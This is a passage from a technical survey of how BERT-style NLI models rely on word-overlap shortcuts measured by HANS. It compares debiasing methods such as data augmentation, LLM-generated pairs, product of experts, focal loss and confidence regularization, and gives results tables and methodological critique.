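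Min and colleagues rank inversion first because of its score on the counterexamples, but the mixture of 405 inverted and passivized pairs did better when valid hypotheses are also counted. Trained with the mixture, BERT accepted 92 percent of the valid lexical overlap hypotheses and rejected 64 percent of the invalid ones, for an average of 78 percent. The best inversion set averaged 75 percent, and ordinary training averaged 62 percent. The mixture probably did better because it also contains reworded sentences that follow from their premises, whereas every inverted pair is labeled "neutral".

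### Scrambled sentences

Shuffled sentences with random labels barely helped BERT in Min's experiment. Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through FORCED INVALIDATION*, got better results by giving scrambled input its own label, "invalid". Their method cuts a sentence into pieces of one, two or three words and shuffles the pieces. They used one scrambled pair for every ordinary pair, so the model saw far more scrambled pairs than in Min's experiment. Because scrambling leaves the words unchanged, a model must use word order to recognize these pairs.

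After this training, BERT flagged at least 94 percent of the scrambled MNLI pairs and only about 1 percent of the intact ones. It also improved on HANS, which contains no scrambled sentences. Its score rose from 0.6 to 38.1 percent on the subsequence counterexamples and from 2.7 to 11.5 percent on the constituent counterexamples. It still accepted more than 99 percent of the valid hypotheses in both groups. On the lexical overlap cases, it rejected more of the invalid hypotheses but also more of the valid ones, which surprised the researchers.

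The subsequence result is better than the inversion result because accuracy barely falls on examples where the premise does entail the hypothesis. But the improvement could be an artifact of scoring. If "invalid" answers count as non-entailment on HANS, BERT may get credit for mistaking an odd but grammatical premise like "The senators paid in the office danced" for a scrambled one. A breakdown of its answers by label would show whether this happens.

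### Pairs written by language models

Templates and sentence swaps cover only the constructions that a researcher thinks of. A language model can write many more kinds of pairs, but if it learned from MNLI, its pairs may contain the same shortcut.

Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, tested whether training on synthetic data makes the error worse. They fine-tuned one copy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to write MNLI-style pairs and another copy to classify them. Then they trained the classifier further on up to 73,080 of the generated pairs and tested it on HANS. They expected its HANS score to fall while its MNLI score rose.

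That happened clearly for only one of six starting points, a classifier trained on 20,000 MNLI pairs. The classifier trained on all of MNLI also dropped on HANS, but not steadily as the amount of generated data grew. In most settings, adding real MNLI pairs left HANS accuracy higher than adding the same number of generated pairs. Zhang and Pavlick also built a biased set in which every entailed hypothesis, and no other, used only the premise's words. Training on it pushed the score on lexical overlap counterexamples towards zero, so the experiment could have detected a strong effect.

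Their counts help explain why ordinary generated data did less harm. Subset hypotheses made up 1.5 percent of pairs in the generated data and 0.6 percent in MNLI, but the overlap rule was right at similar rates, about 92 and 90 percent of the time. Counterexamples were also about twice as common in the generated data, at 0.12 percent of pairs against 0.06 percent. Some of the generated counterexamples may have had wrong labels, because the researchers kept every pair that had the right format.

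Generated data can do more good if researchers remove the pairs that support a shortcut. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, measure how strongly a feature x gives away a label l with the statistic

z(x, l) = (p̂(l | x) − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of pairs with the feature, p̂(l | x) is the share of those that have the label, and p₀ is 1/3, the share one would expect if the feature revealed nothing. For subset pairs and entailment in MNLI, McCoy's counts give p̂ = 0.892 and a z of about 58, so the imbalance is 58 standard errors from what chance would produce. The method uses the statistic as follows:

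1. Fine-tune GPT-2, a model that writes text, to produce a premise, a label and a hypothesis in the style of SNLI or MNLI. A penalty discourages hypotheses that don't fit their label.
2. Train it further to avoid features that give away the label. These include single words, word pairs, sentence length, the share of overlapping words, and the guess of a model that sees only the hypothesis.
3. Generate four or five million pairs, and keep those whose label a RoBERTa classifier considers more than 95 percent likely.
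4. Go through the remaining pairs in batches. Reject any pair that has one of the 20 features with the highest z for its label, and update the statistics after each batch.

The second step avoids generating many pairs that would be thrown away. Without it, the filter rejected about 85 percent of the pairs generated from SNLI. In the finished SNLI dataset, the z-statistic for the association between full word overlap and entailment fell from 117 to 17.

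Wu and colleagues trained BERT on several versions of the new data. Keeping all of MNLI and adding about 360,000 generated pairs raised the overall HANS score from 54.4 to 62.6 percent and MNLI accuracy from 84.1 to 85.1. Filtering MNLI as well raised the HANS score to 67.7 percent but lowered MNLI accuracy to 83.4. Larger models gained less, with RoBERTa-large rising from 75.7 to 78.7 percent on HANS. Combining the new data with product of experts, a change to the training objective, produced a HANS score of 68.8 percent, compared with 63.4 for product of experts alone.

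The 13-point gain is large, but the starting score was low. According to *Generalization in NLI* (2021), published HANS scores for the smaller BERT after ordinary training range from 50.0 to 62.5 percent, so the best result is only about five points above the top of that range. The new models' scores also varied by several points between runs. Wu's group reports only overall HANS scores, without separate figures for the valid hypotheses.

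Because the filter covers many features at once, the method should also help with other biases. On the hard subsets of SNLI and MNLI, which leave out pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets right, accuracy rose by two to three points. On a suite of seven robustness tests, BERT's average rose from 71.2 to 75.4 percent, but the suite includes HANS, and the other six tests gained only 2.7 points on average. The score on the part of the suite that includes Naik's test with "and true is true" barely changed, from 69.2 to 69.3 percent.

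Filtering alone would not have been enough. When Wu's group filtered SNLI without adding generated pairs, only 127,000 of its 549,000 pairs remained. A model trained on those pairs did no better on the hard subset than one trained on all of SNLI, and it scored more than five points lower on the ordinary test.

*Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) applies a related idea to larger models, fine-tuning them on data in which features such as word overlap no longer help predict the answer. On the HANS counterexamples, these models gave the correct label a very low probability less often than models fine-tuned in the ordinary way. But that comparison leaves out the valid hypotheses, so the models may simply have become less likely to answer "entailment".

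Another approach is to have a language model rewrite existing pairs. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, looked for two-word phrases in SNLI hypotheses that give away the label, such as "nobody is", which always goes with contradiction. His score for a phrase w and a label l is

log(count(w, l)) × log(P(l | w) / P(l))

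Taking the logarithm of the count keeps very common phrases like "in the" from dominating the list. GPT-5 mini then rewrote the premise with as few changes as possible, so that the correct label for the same hypothesis changed. Two language models checked each new pair, and Román Jaimes kept only the pairs that both approved. Each phrase then occurred equally often with two labels, so it no longer revealed the correct one.

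He fine-tuned ELECTRA-Small, a compact relative of BERT, on 14,631 original pairs and their rewrites. The share of test cases in which the model labeled both the original and its rewrite correctly rose from 63.5 to 81.0 percent. Training only on these pairs lowered accuracy on ordinary SNLI from 89.4 to 84.1 percent. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs, randomly resampled on each pass, kept it at 88.4 percent without lowering the score on the new test. The same rewriting process produced the training and test pairs, so part of the gain may come from the model learning how GPT-5 mini edits.

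Román Jaimes did not test the model on HANS, and there is reason to doubt that his method would help there. Because he keeps the hypothesis fixed, its words alone no longer predict the label, but the rewritten premise can share more or fewer words with it. He instructed GPT-5 mini to write a premise that explicitly confirms the hypothesis when the new label is entailment, and the easiest way to do that is to copy the hypothesis's words. To make a premise entail "A tall human standing", for instance, GPT-5 mini inserted "tall" before "man". Many edits of this kind would strengthen the link between word overlap and entailment. Weakening that link would require premises that contain all the hypothesis's words but don't entail it.

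## Changing the training objective instead of the data

Generating counterexamples takes work, and a model may learn only the constructions that the generator covers. In 2019 three research groups independently kept MNLI as it was and changed the loss instead, so that a model learns little from pairs whose labels word overlap already predicts. Each group built a second, much simpler model that predicts labels from word overlap alone. Its predictions determine how much the main model learns from each pair, and only the main model is tested.

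### A model that sees only the shortcut

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, reduce each MNLI pair to five features:

1. whether the hypothesis is an unbroken run of the premise's words
2. whether all its words occur in the premise
3. the share of its words that occur in the premise
4. the average distance from a word in one sentence to the closest word in the other, using word vectors (lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings near each other)
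5. the largest of those distances

A linear classifier turns these features into a probability for each label. Clark's group makes it give "neutral" and "contradiction" the same probability, so it only separates entailment from non-entailment. Because the classifier has almost no information about sentence structure, a high probability on the correct label shows that overlap alone is enough to make that distinction for the pair.

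The other two groups chose slightly different features. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, also check whether the hypothesis is a constituent of the premise, and train both models at the same time. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, use the word vectors of the shared and unshared words, along with negation and sentence length. Their shortcut-only model ignores word order but still gets 65.4 percent on MNLI, and it accepts every counterexample in HANS.

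### Reweighting and product of experts

Let b_k be the probability that the shortcut-only model gives to label k, p_k the main model's probability, and y the correct label. Ordinary training minimizes −log p_y. The new losses are:

- **Example reweighting:** −(1 − b_y) log p_y. A pair counts for less the better the shortcut predicts its label.
- **Debiased focal loss:** −(1 − b_y)^γ log p_y. This is the version from Karimi Mahabadi's group, usually with γ = 2, which makes the differences between weights larger.
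- **Product of experts:** −log q_y, where q_k = p_k b_k / Σⱼ p_j b_j. The two models' probabilities are multiplied and rescaled to add up to 1, and the loss depends on this combined prediction.

In a product of experts, the main model only has to supply what the shortcut-only model lacks. The gradient of the loss with respect to the main model's score for the correct label is q_y − 1, and its size shows how strongly the pair pushes that score up. One training step on a subset hypothesis works like this:

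1. The shortcut-only model gives 0.89 to entailment and 0.055 to each of the other labels. This is close to the true share of entailments among MNLI's subset pairs.
2. The main model has learned nothing yet and gives each label 1/3. Multiplying and rescaling therefore returns the shortcut-only model's own probabilities.
3. If the pair is an entailment, the gradient has size 1 − 0.89 = 0.11.
4. If the pair is a counterexample, labeled "neutral" for instance, the gradient has size 1 − 0.055 = 0.945.

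Ordinary training would push with a strength of 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 on both pairs. The difference persists as the main model improves. Once the main model gives the counterexample's correct label a probability of 0.9, ordinary training would push with a strength of only 0.10, while a product of experts still pushes with a strength of 0.49 because the combined prediction for that label is only 0.51.

MNLI has about eight entailed subset pairs for each counterexample, and the new losses offset that imbalance. McCoy's group counted 2,158 entailed subset pairs and 261 counterexamples. The table applies the same probabilities to all of them and shows their total push on the "entailment" score, up or down, at the start of training.

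| Loss | Push up from entailed pairs | Push down from counterexamples | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1,439 | 87 | +1,352 |
| Example reweighting | 158 | 82 | +76 |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 17 | 78 | −60 |
| Product of experts | 237 | 232 | +5 |

With a product of experts, the pushes toward accepting and rejecting subset hypotheses almost cancel, because the shortcut-only model already predicts entailment about as often as entailment is the correct label. Accepting every subset hypothesis therefore doesn't lower the main model's loss, but using anything that separates the valid ones from the invalid ones, such as word order, still does. The focal loss slightly favors rejecting subset hypotheses. In practice, shortcut-only models use more than one feature, so the cancellation is less exact.

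Clark and colleagues also give a probabilistic argument for multiplying the predictions. Split a pair x into its overlap features x_b and everything else, x_r. If the two are independent once the label is known, Bayes' rule gives

p(y | x) ∝ p(y | x_r) · p(y | x_b) / p(y)

The shortcut-only model estimates the second factor, so the main model only has to estimate the first. The p(y) term drops out because MNLI's labels are about equally common.

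Clark's group built an artificial case in which the independence assumption fails. They added one token to MNLI hypotheses that usually indicated the correct label, and another that showed whether the first was reliable. When the first token was unreliable, the main model should have ignored it and assigned the label it indicated a probability of about 33 percent. The model assigned that label 22.5 percent because it had learned to cancel out the shortcut-only model's contribution.

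Their remedy, the learned-mixin, has the main model learn how much weight to give the shortcut on each pair: q_k ∝ p_k · b_k^g(x), where g(x) is a learned, non-negative number. This fixed the artificial case. But the main model can also set g(x) to zero and learn the shortcut itself, so the group added a penalty to discourage this.

### Lowering confidence instead of the weight

These losses effectively shrink the training set if the main model learns little from pairs whose labels can be predicted from word overlap. *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) examined a model trained with product of experts and found that most of its lost MNLI accuracy came from such pairs. Adding the shortcut-only model back at test time restored the accuracy on MNLI but also brought back the poor performance on HANS.

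Their alternative, confidence regularization, uses every pair but teaches the model to be less certain when overlap explains the label:

1. Train a BERT model on MNLI in the ordinary way. This is the teacher, and it gives each training pair the probabilities t_k.
2. Let β = b_y, the shortcut-only model's probability for the correct label. Flatten the teacher's probabilities to s_k = t_k^(1−β) / Σⱼ t_j^(1−β).
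3. Train a new BERT model to reproduce the flattened probabilities, with the loss −Σ_k s_k log p_k.

If the teacher gives an entailed subset pair the probabilities 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, and β is 0.89, the new model's targets are about 0.43, 0.28 and 0.28. Entailment is still the most likely label, so the new model still learns the right answer from the pair. For a counterexample, β is only 0.055, and a teacher probability of 0.90 on the correct label becomes 0.88.

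The formula also has a weakness because the correct label affects the targets only through β. If the teacher wrongly accepts a counterexample, the low β leaves that mistake almost unchanged in the targets, and the new model learns to copy it.

Copying a teacher alone accounts for about 40 percent of the method's gain on HANS. In Utama's experiments, ordinary BERT scored 61.1 percent, a copy trained on the teacher's unflattened probabilities scored 64.4, and the full method scored 69.1.

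### Shortcuts that nobody has named

All these methods require someone to know that word overlap is the problem. Two papers from 2020 replace the hand-chosen features with an ordinary language model that is too weak to learn much beyond shortcuts.

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, fine-tune BERT for three passes over only 2,000 MNLI examples. They base this on an experiment in which they added to some MNLI hypotheses a number that usually indicated the correct label. Early in training, BERT got nearly 100 percent of test pairs right when the number indicated the correct label and almost none when it indicated a wrong one. The few-shot results of Rajaee's group fit this pattern.

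Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, limit the size of the weak model instead of its training data. They fine-tune TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters against BERT's 110 million, on all of MNLI. It scores 67 percent on MNLI, and on HANS it accepts 99.8 percent of the valid hypotheses and 99.6 percent of the invalid ones. The group also sorted 1,000 training pairs on which TinyBERT was confidently wrong, and the errors showed that it had learned two known shortcuts without any guidance. It had labeled 51 percent of the pairs entailments, mostly pairs with at least five words in common, and 46 percent contradictions, nearly all with a negation word in the hypothesis.

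Both approaches assume that a weak model learns shortcuts before it learns the real task, and that it is confidently wrong on the counterexamples. The first assumption seems fairly safe for word overlap. When Utama's group trained ten weak models on different samples, they got 79 to 85 percent of the pairs right that overlap features could solve, but only 56 to 59 percent of the rest. (One further run failed to learn anything, which is easy to notice and repeat.)

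These approaches also weaken the main model's training on some legitimate inferences, because they treat everything the weak model gets right as a shortcut. When Sanh's group used a weak model with 41 million parameters, the main model rejected 97 percent of the HANS counterexamples but accepted only 3 percent of the valid hypotheses, and its MNLI accuracy fell to 28 percent. As the weak model improves, the main model learns mostly from the pairs that the weak model gets wrong, where the opposite of the shortcut is a good rule.

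He and colleagues saw the same reversal when they deleted every MNLI pair that their shortcut-only model got right and trained BERT on the rest. BERT then rejected nearly every hypothesis in HANS, including the valid ones, and scored 51.7 percent on MNLI. A milder loss works better because it still gives some weight to the pairs that support the shortcut.

### Results on HANS

The table shows how BERT's scores, in percent, changed from ordinary training to each method. The results are from 2019 and 2020 and are for the smaller version of BERT. Researchers still test these methods, as Ravuru and Srivastava did in 2026. Where a paper reports separate scores for the three heuristics, the table gives their average.

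| Method | MNLI | Valid hypotheses accepted | Counterexamples rejected | HANS average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting (Clark and colleagues) | 84.2 → 83.5 | 98 → 78 | 26 → 61 | 62.4 → 69.2 |
| Product of experts (Clark and colleagues) | 84.2 → 83.0 | 98 → 65 | 26 → 71 | 62.4 → 67.9 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty (Clark and colleagues) | 84.2 → 84.0 | 98 → 96 | 26 → 36 | 62.4 → 66.2 |
| Product of experts (He and colleagues) | 84.5 → 81.7 | 100 → 92 | 4 → 45 | 52 → 69 |
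| Product of experts (Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues) | 84.5 → 84.2 | 98 → 96 | 25 → 37 | 61.9 → 66.3 |
| Debiased focal loss (Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues) | 84.5 → 84.0 | 98 → 90 | 25 → 49 | 61.9 → 69.3 |
| Confidence regularization (Utama and colleagues) | 84.3 → 84.3 | – | – | 61.1 → 69.1 |
| Product of experts, briefly trained BERT (Utama and colleagues) | 84.5 → 80.7 | – | – | 61.5 → 68.5 |
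| Product of experts, TinyBERT (Sanh and colleagues) | 84.5 → 81.4 | 98 → 81 | 27 → 56 | 62.4 → 68.8 |
| The same plus ordinary loss (Sanh and colleagues) | 84.5 → 83.3 | 98 → 95 | 27 → 41 | 62.4 → 67.9 |

He's group published F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. The percentages shown here are approximate conversions of those scores, which are possible because the two halves of HANS are the same size.

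The methods' rejection rates for counterexamples range from 36 to 71 percent, but their averages, in the last column, all fall between 66 and 69 percent. The average is the fairer measure of progress because it rises only if a model gets better at telling valid hypotheses from invalid ones. With ordinary training, BERT typically accepted valid hypotheses about 24 points more often than invalid ones. The new methods widened that gap to between 32 and 39 points. This is an improvement, but much of the rise in rejected counterexamples comes from answering "entailment" less often.

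Clark's version of product of experts is the clearest example. On the lexical overlap pairs, it rejected 81 percent of the invalid hypotheses but accepted only 54 percent of the valid ones. One possible cause is that Clark's group trained its shortcut-only model with equal total weight on entailed and non-entailed pairs, although only about a third of MNLI's pairs are entailed. When overlap doesn't help predict a pair's label, the shortcut-only model would then give entailment a probability of 0.5 and the other two labels 0.25 each. The main model would have to underestimate the probability of entailment to correct for this, and it would still do so when tested alone. This can't be the only cause, because Sanh's model lost 17 points on valid hypotheses without this weighting.

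Some methods avoid most of this loss. The learned-mixin still accepted 96 percent of the valid hypotheses, and mixing in the ordinary training objective raised Sanh's figure from 81 to 95 percent, but both rejected fewer counterexamples. Confidence regularization did best on MNLI, where it lost no accuracy, but *Mind the Trade-off* reports its HANS scores by heuristic and not by label, so they don't show how many valid hypotheses it accepted. Almost all of its gain on HANS came from subsequences (52.7 to 66.5 percent) and constituents (57.9 to 67.2), while its score on lexical overlap barely changed (72.4 to 73.3).

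The results also vary between runs. Over five runs, the standard deviation of the HANS average was 1.2 points for confidence regularization and 2.6 for product of experts. Sanh's group found deviations of 8.1 points on valid hypotheses and 5.9 on counterexamples over six runs. For the focal loss, Karimi Mahabadi's group reports a deviation of 0.2 points in the average over four runs, but within each heuristic the deviations were 4 to 5 points for valid hypotheses and 3 to 9 for counterexamples. The models from different runs evidently differed in how often they predicted "entailment", and these differences canceled out in the average.

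The gain reported by He's group looks the largest, mainly because their ordinary BERT started so low. They trained that BERT for four passes through MNLI, against eight for the new method. Tu's group had found that longer training can improve HANS scores on its own, so some of the gain may come from the extra passes. Another result from He's group strengthens that suspicion. When they repeated the experiment with a shortcut-only model that saw only the hypothesis, and so couldn't measure overlap, the HANS average still rose to about 67 percent. When Karimi Mahabadi's group used a hypothesis-only model but kept the number of passes the same as for ordinary training, the HANS score did not improve.

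A test by another group supports the gains reported in Clark's paper. In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) trained BERT with the predictions of Clark's shortcut-only model. BERT's HANS score rose from 63.8 percent to 69.2 percent with reweighting and to 71.0 percent with product of experts.

### Tuning on the test

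HANS has no development set, so researchers can tune a method for it only on the test set. Clark's group chose the strength of the learned-mixin's penalty this way and calls this an important caveat. Karimi Mahabadi's group fixed γ at 2 for their main result, then separately tried five values on HANS. The best, γ = 3, raised the HANS average from 69.3 to 72.0 percent but lowered MNLI accuracy from 84.0 to 82.8 percent.

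The other methods in the table (reweighting, the plain product of experts and confidence regularization) have no setting that needs this kind of tuning. However, hand-chosen features can also bring in knowledge of the test, because several of them restate the definitions that McCoy's group used to build HANS. Clark's group replies that knowing a general strategy that models tend to adopt is different from training on examples like those in the test.

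The weak-model methods are a better test because they don't use the definitions. Utama's group chose the size of the weak model's training sample using only MNLI. They required the weak model to get 60 to 70 percent of the unseen training pairs right and to make more than 90 percent of its predictions with high confidence. Their final model averaged 68.5 percent on HANS, about the same as Clark's 67.9 percent with hand-chosen features. The gain therefore doesn't require telling the model what HANS tests, although using the weak model lowered MNLI accuracy more than using hand-chosen features did.

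### The shortcut remains inside the model

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that models that relied less on overlap represented it more clearly. They trained a linear probe to tell from BERT's final vector at the classification marker whether a pair had a subset hypothesis. They trained a second probe to detect hypotheses that are unbroken runs of words from the premise. For each probe, half of the pairs had the feature.

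They measured how easily the probe finds the feature using minimum description length, as Lovering's group had done. They divided the number of bits needed to send the answers without a model by the number needed with the probe's help. This ratio is called compression, and a higher value means that the feature is easier to extract. The table gives averages over five runs, with standard deviations for the HANS scores.

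| Training | Compression: subset | Lexical overlap counterexamples rejected (%) | Compression: unbroken run | Subsequence counterexamples rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary | 3.2 | 39 ± 19 | 3.2 | 7 ± 3 |
| Product of experts, hand-chosen features | 4.0 | 65 ± 5 | 4.2 | 17 ± 2 |
| Focal loss, hand-chosen features | 4.0 | 67 ± 10 | 4.4 | 28 ± 7 |
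| Confidence regularization, briefly trained BERT | 4.6 | 53 ± 14 | 4.3 | 18 ± 6 |
| Focal loss, TinyBERT | 4.8 | 75 ± 5 | 4.6 | 46 ± 7 |

Fine-tuning on MNLI makes overlap easier to extract from a model's representations, and debiasing methods make it easier still. However, ease of extraction, measured as compression, is only loosely related to performance on HANS. Confidence regularization has higher compression than product of experts but rejects fewer of the lexical overlap counterexamples. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) confirmed the main finding on three datasets, including MNLI. Every method it tested made several shortcuts easier to extract, except its own, DCT, which made them harder to extract.

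These findings are compatible with a real improvement on HANS. The losses change how overlap should affect the answer, but they don't require the model to stop representing it. A model has to recognize subset hypotheses to apply a stricter standard to them. In Clark's artificial case, the main model also had to detect the shortcut to cancel it out. He and colleagues argue that a model shouldn't discard such features, because they carry information that the task requires. They see the link between the feature and the label as the problem.

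The findings undermine the claim that these methods make a model look for deeper features instead. They also suggest that the improvement could be easy to undo. Utama's group has some evidence of this from annealing, which gradually reduces the weak model's influence during training. A little annealing raised MNLI accuracy by 1.2 points and lowered the HANS average by 1.7 points. In a related experiment on question pairs, they let the loss return fully to the ordinary one by the end of training, and the model's score on questions with rearranged words fell back to where it had been without any correction.

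### Other designs and larger models

*Generalization in NLI* tested HEX, a method that tries to remove the shortcut from the model's internal vectors. HEX trains a simple model on surface features and keeps only the part of BERT's representation that differs most from the simple model's. It failed, scoring 56 percent on MNLI and 51 percent on HANS. The paper suggests that BERT's final vector may contain more information about the predicted label than about the input, which would leave HEX little to remove.

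Two changes to the architecture failed as well. A Siamese network processes the premise and the hypothesis separately, so it can't match their words directly. It scored between 51 and 53 percent on HANS. Adapters are small trainable layers added to a pretrained network whose weights stay fixed. They should protect what the network learned in pretraining, but BERT-large scored 57 percent with adapters and 72 percent with ordinary fine-tuning. RoBERTa-large scored 76 percent with adapters and 80 percent without them. This is evidence against forgetting as the main cause of the overlap error, although the adapter scores come from single runs.

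Larger models did much better without a special loss. With a widely used training program, BERT models of up to 42 million parameters scored about 50 percent on HANS, BERT-base, with 110 million, scored 54 percent, and BERT-large, with 340 million, scored 72 percent. Size is not the only factor, since ALBERT-base, which reuses the same weights in all its layers and has only 11 million parameters, scored 67 percent. RoBERTa-base did about as well as BERT-large with little more than a third as many parameters, perhaps because it was pretrained for longer.

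Ordinary BERT-base can score as well on HANS as models trained with the best of the new losses. When the researchers fine-tuned it with their own training program, it averaged 69 percent over 16 runs, compared with 54 percent for the widely used program. Its MNLI accuracy was almost the same, at 84.0 and 83.7 percent. The change of software made a bigger difference on HANS than most of the new losses did. The comparisons within each paper are still informative where both models had the same software and the same amount of training, but they don't show whether the losses would improve a baseline that already scores 69 percent.

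## Whether the gains carry over to other datasets

HANS uses a small vocabulary and thirty sentence patterns, so a method that improves only HANS scores has little practical value. What matters is transfer, meaning improvement on test data that the training change was not built for. Transfer can reach different distances, and the evidence is different at each:

- to the other overlap heuristics, for example from reordered words to unbroken runs
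- to other tests with high overlap, which use new constructions or even a new task
- to tests of unrelated shortcuts, such as guessing the label from the hypothesis alone
- to general NLI datasets such as SNLI, which nobody designed around a shortcut

The gains are uneven at the first distance, mixed at the second and third, and absent from the overall scores at the fourth.

### From reordered words to runs and clauses

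Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI with several methods, using three random seeds for each. In one method, product of experts, the main model gains little from learning what a shortcut-only model already predicts. Their shortcut-only model takes yes-or-no features as input, three for word overlap and the others for negation, words like "always" and "never", and sentence length. Another method, Just Train Twice, trains a model normally, then trains again with extra weight on the pairs the first model got wrong.

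The table shows the percentage of HANS counterexamples that each model rejected, with the standard deviation over the three seeds. The last column shows the percentage of valid hypotheses that each model accepted, calculated from the overall HANS scores.

| Training | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | Valid hypotheses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 10 ± 10 | 1 ± 1 | 5 ± 1 | 99 |
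| BERT, product of experts | 54 ± 19 | 15 ± 3 | 29 ± 2 | 95 |
| BERT, Just Train Twice | 34 ± 7 | 26 ± 4 | 34 ± 1 | 85 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 81 ± 6 | 30 ± 7 | 41 ± 4 | 98 |
| RoBERTa, product of experts | 88 ± 3 | 36 ± 5 | 52 ± 4 | 97 |
| RoBERTa, Just Train Twice | 74 ± 3 | 37 ± 2 | 40 ± 2 | 94 |

With product of experts, BERT gained 45 points on lexical overlap, 24 on constituents and only 14 on subsequences. The shortcut-only model's three overlap features check whether the sentences share more than two words, more than half the words of the shorter sentence, or more than 40 percent of all their distinct words. None depends on word order, so the model gets much the same input for all three kinds of HANS pairs, and the features don't explain the difference in gains. The difference more likely comes from what BERT can use once overlap no longer helps. BERT seems to pick up word order easily,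 but not the structure of a sentence like "The managers near the scientist resigned". Min's group saw a similar pattern with a very different method, when training on swapped subjects and objects helped with other reorderings but much less with subsequences and constituents.

The largest gain, on lexical overlap, is also the least certain. In three runs with product of experts, BERT rejected 51, 75 and 37 percent of the counterexamples. The three ordinary runs in the same experiment averaged 9.5 percent, so none can have scored above 29 percent, and even the worst product-of-experts run did better. But when McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 100 times in the ordinary way, scores on these counterexamples ranged from 5 to 55 percent, so chance could produce two of the three results. The gains on subsequences and constituents are smaller but steadier. On subsequences, the product-of-experts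 average of 15 percent is slightly above the best of those 100 ordinary runs.

Just Train Twice spreads its gains more evenly, but partly because BERT then rejects more hypotheses of every kind, including 15 percent of the valid ones. Ravuru and Srivastava state that acceptance of valid hypotheses stayed above 97 percent for all but one method, but their overall scores don't support that figure for Just Train Twice. Just Train Twice lowered RoBERTa's lexical overlap score by six points.

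RoBERTa shows the same ranking of the three heuristics without any correction. It rejects 81 percent of the invalid reorderings in the lexical overlap part of HANS but only 30 percent of the invalid subsequences. Better pretraining and a better loss both help most with word order.

### Other tests with high overlap

Comparative sentences are a fairly clean test of transfer to a new construction, because HANS has none. McCoy and colleagues used part of the set from Dasgupta's group to test the BERT model they had trained on MNLI and HANS-like pairs. In one premise, a famous and arrogant cat is no nastier than a dog with glasses and a white dress, and the hypothesis swaps the two animals. HANS also differs from this set in vocabulary, and its sentences are more plausible. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

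| BERT's training data | Follows: short | Follows: long | Does not follow: short | Does not follow: long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 100 | 100 | 28 | 26 |
| MNLI and HANS-like pairs | 100 | 100 | 73 | 33 |

On the short pairs, BERT's rejection rate for invalid hypotheses rose by 45 points, and it still accepted all the valid ones, so it had become better at telling the two apart, not just more likely to reject. On the long pairs, it gained only seven points. McCoy's group suggests that sentence length explains the difference, since most HANS sentences are short.

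This is real transfer, but to a similar construction. The added pairs included sentences with subject and object swapped, and a reversed comparative also swaps two noun phrases. The result doesn't show that the same training would help with a new construction that keeps the words in order. Within HANS, BERT did well on some constructions left out of training but failed completely on passives. The comparison also uses only one model of each kind, and ordinary BERT models differ from one another most on swaps.

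A different task can test whether a method works beyond NLI. In Quora Question Pairs, questions that share many words usually mean the same thing. PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) is a test set of questions with high overlap that often differ in meaning. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, used it along with HANS. An example is forgettable if a model classifies it correctly at some point in training and wrongly later, or never gets it right. Their method has three steps:

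1. Train a small model for five passes through the data and record which examples it forgets or never learns. Their best choice averages the word vectors of each sentence separately and ignores word order.
2. Fine-tune BERT on the full training set for three passes.
3. Fine-tune it for three more passes on the forgettable examples alone, with a smaller learning rate.

For MNLI, the first step picks out 63,390 of the 392,703 training pairs as forgettable. It needs no definition of overlap, yet it finds pairs that contradict the shortcut. Yaghoobzadeh's group measured overlap as *SEA-NLI* does, dividing shared words by distinct words. Across MNLI, the average overlap was 0.33 for entailments and 0.22 for non-entailments. Among the forgettable pairs, it was 0.26 for entailments and 0.30 for non-entailments.

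The third step raised BERT's HANS score from 62.9 to 70.5 percent but lowered its MNLI accuracy from 84.4 to 83.1. Extra training on the same number of random pairs raised the HANS score only to 63.6, so the choice of pairs matters. For PAWS, the group repeated the whole procedure with models trained on the Quora questions.

| Model | Quora questions: before → after | PAWS: before → after |
|---|---|---|
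| BERT-base | 90.9 → 89.0 | 34.5 → 48.8 |
| BERT-large | 91.2 → 88.3 | 36.0 → 54.4 |
| XLNet-base | 90.9 → 88.2 | 37.1 → 55.2 |
| XLNet-large | 89.2 → 87.8 | 48.4 → 65.2 |

All four models gained 14 to 18 points on PAWS and lost one to three points on ordinary questions. Yaghoobzadeh's group notes that some labels in the Quora data are wrong, which may account for part of the loss. Utama and colleagues' method, confidence regularization, makes a model less certain when overlap explains the label. It raised BERT's PAWS score by less, from 34.3 to 39.8 percent, with a similar loss on ordinary questions.

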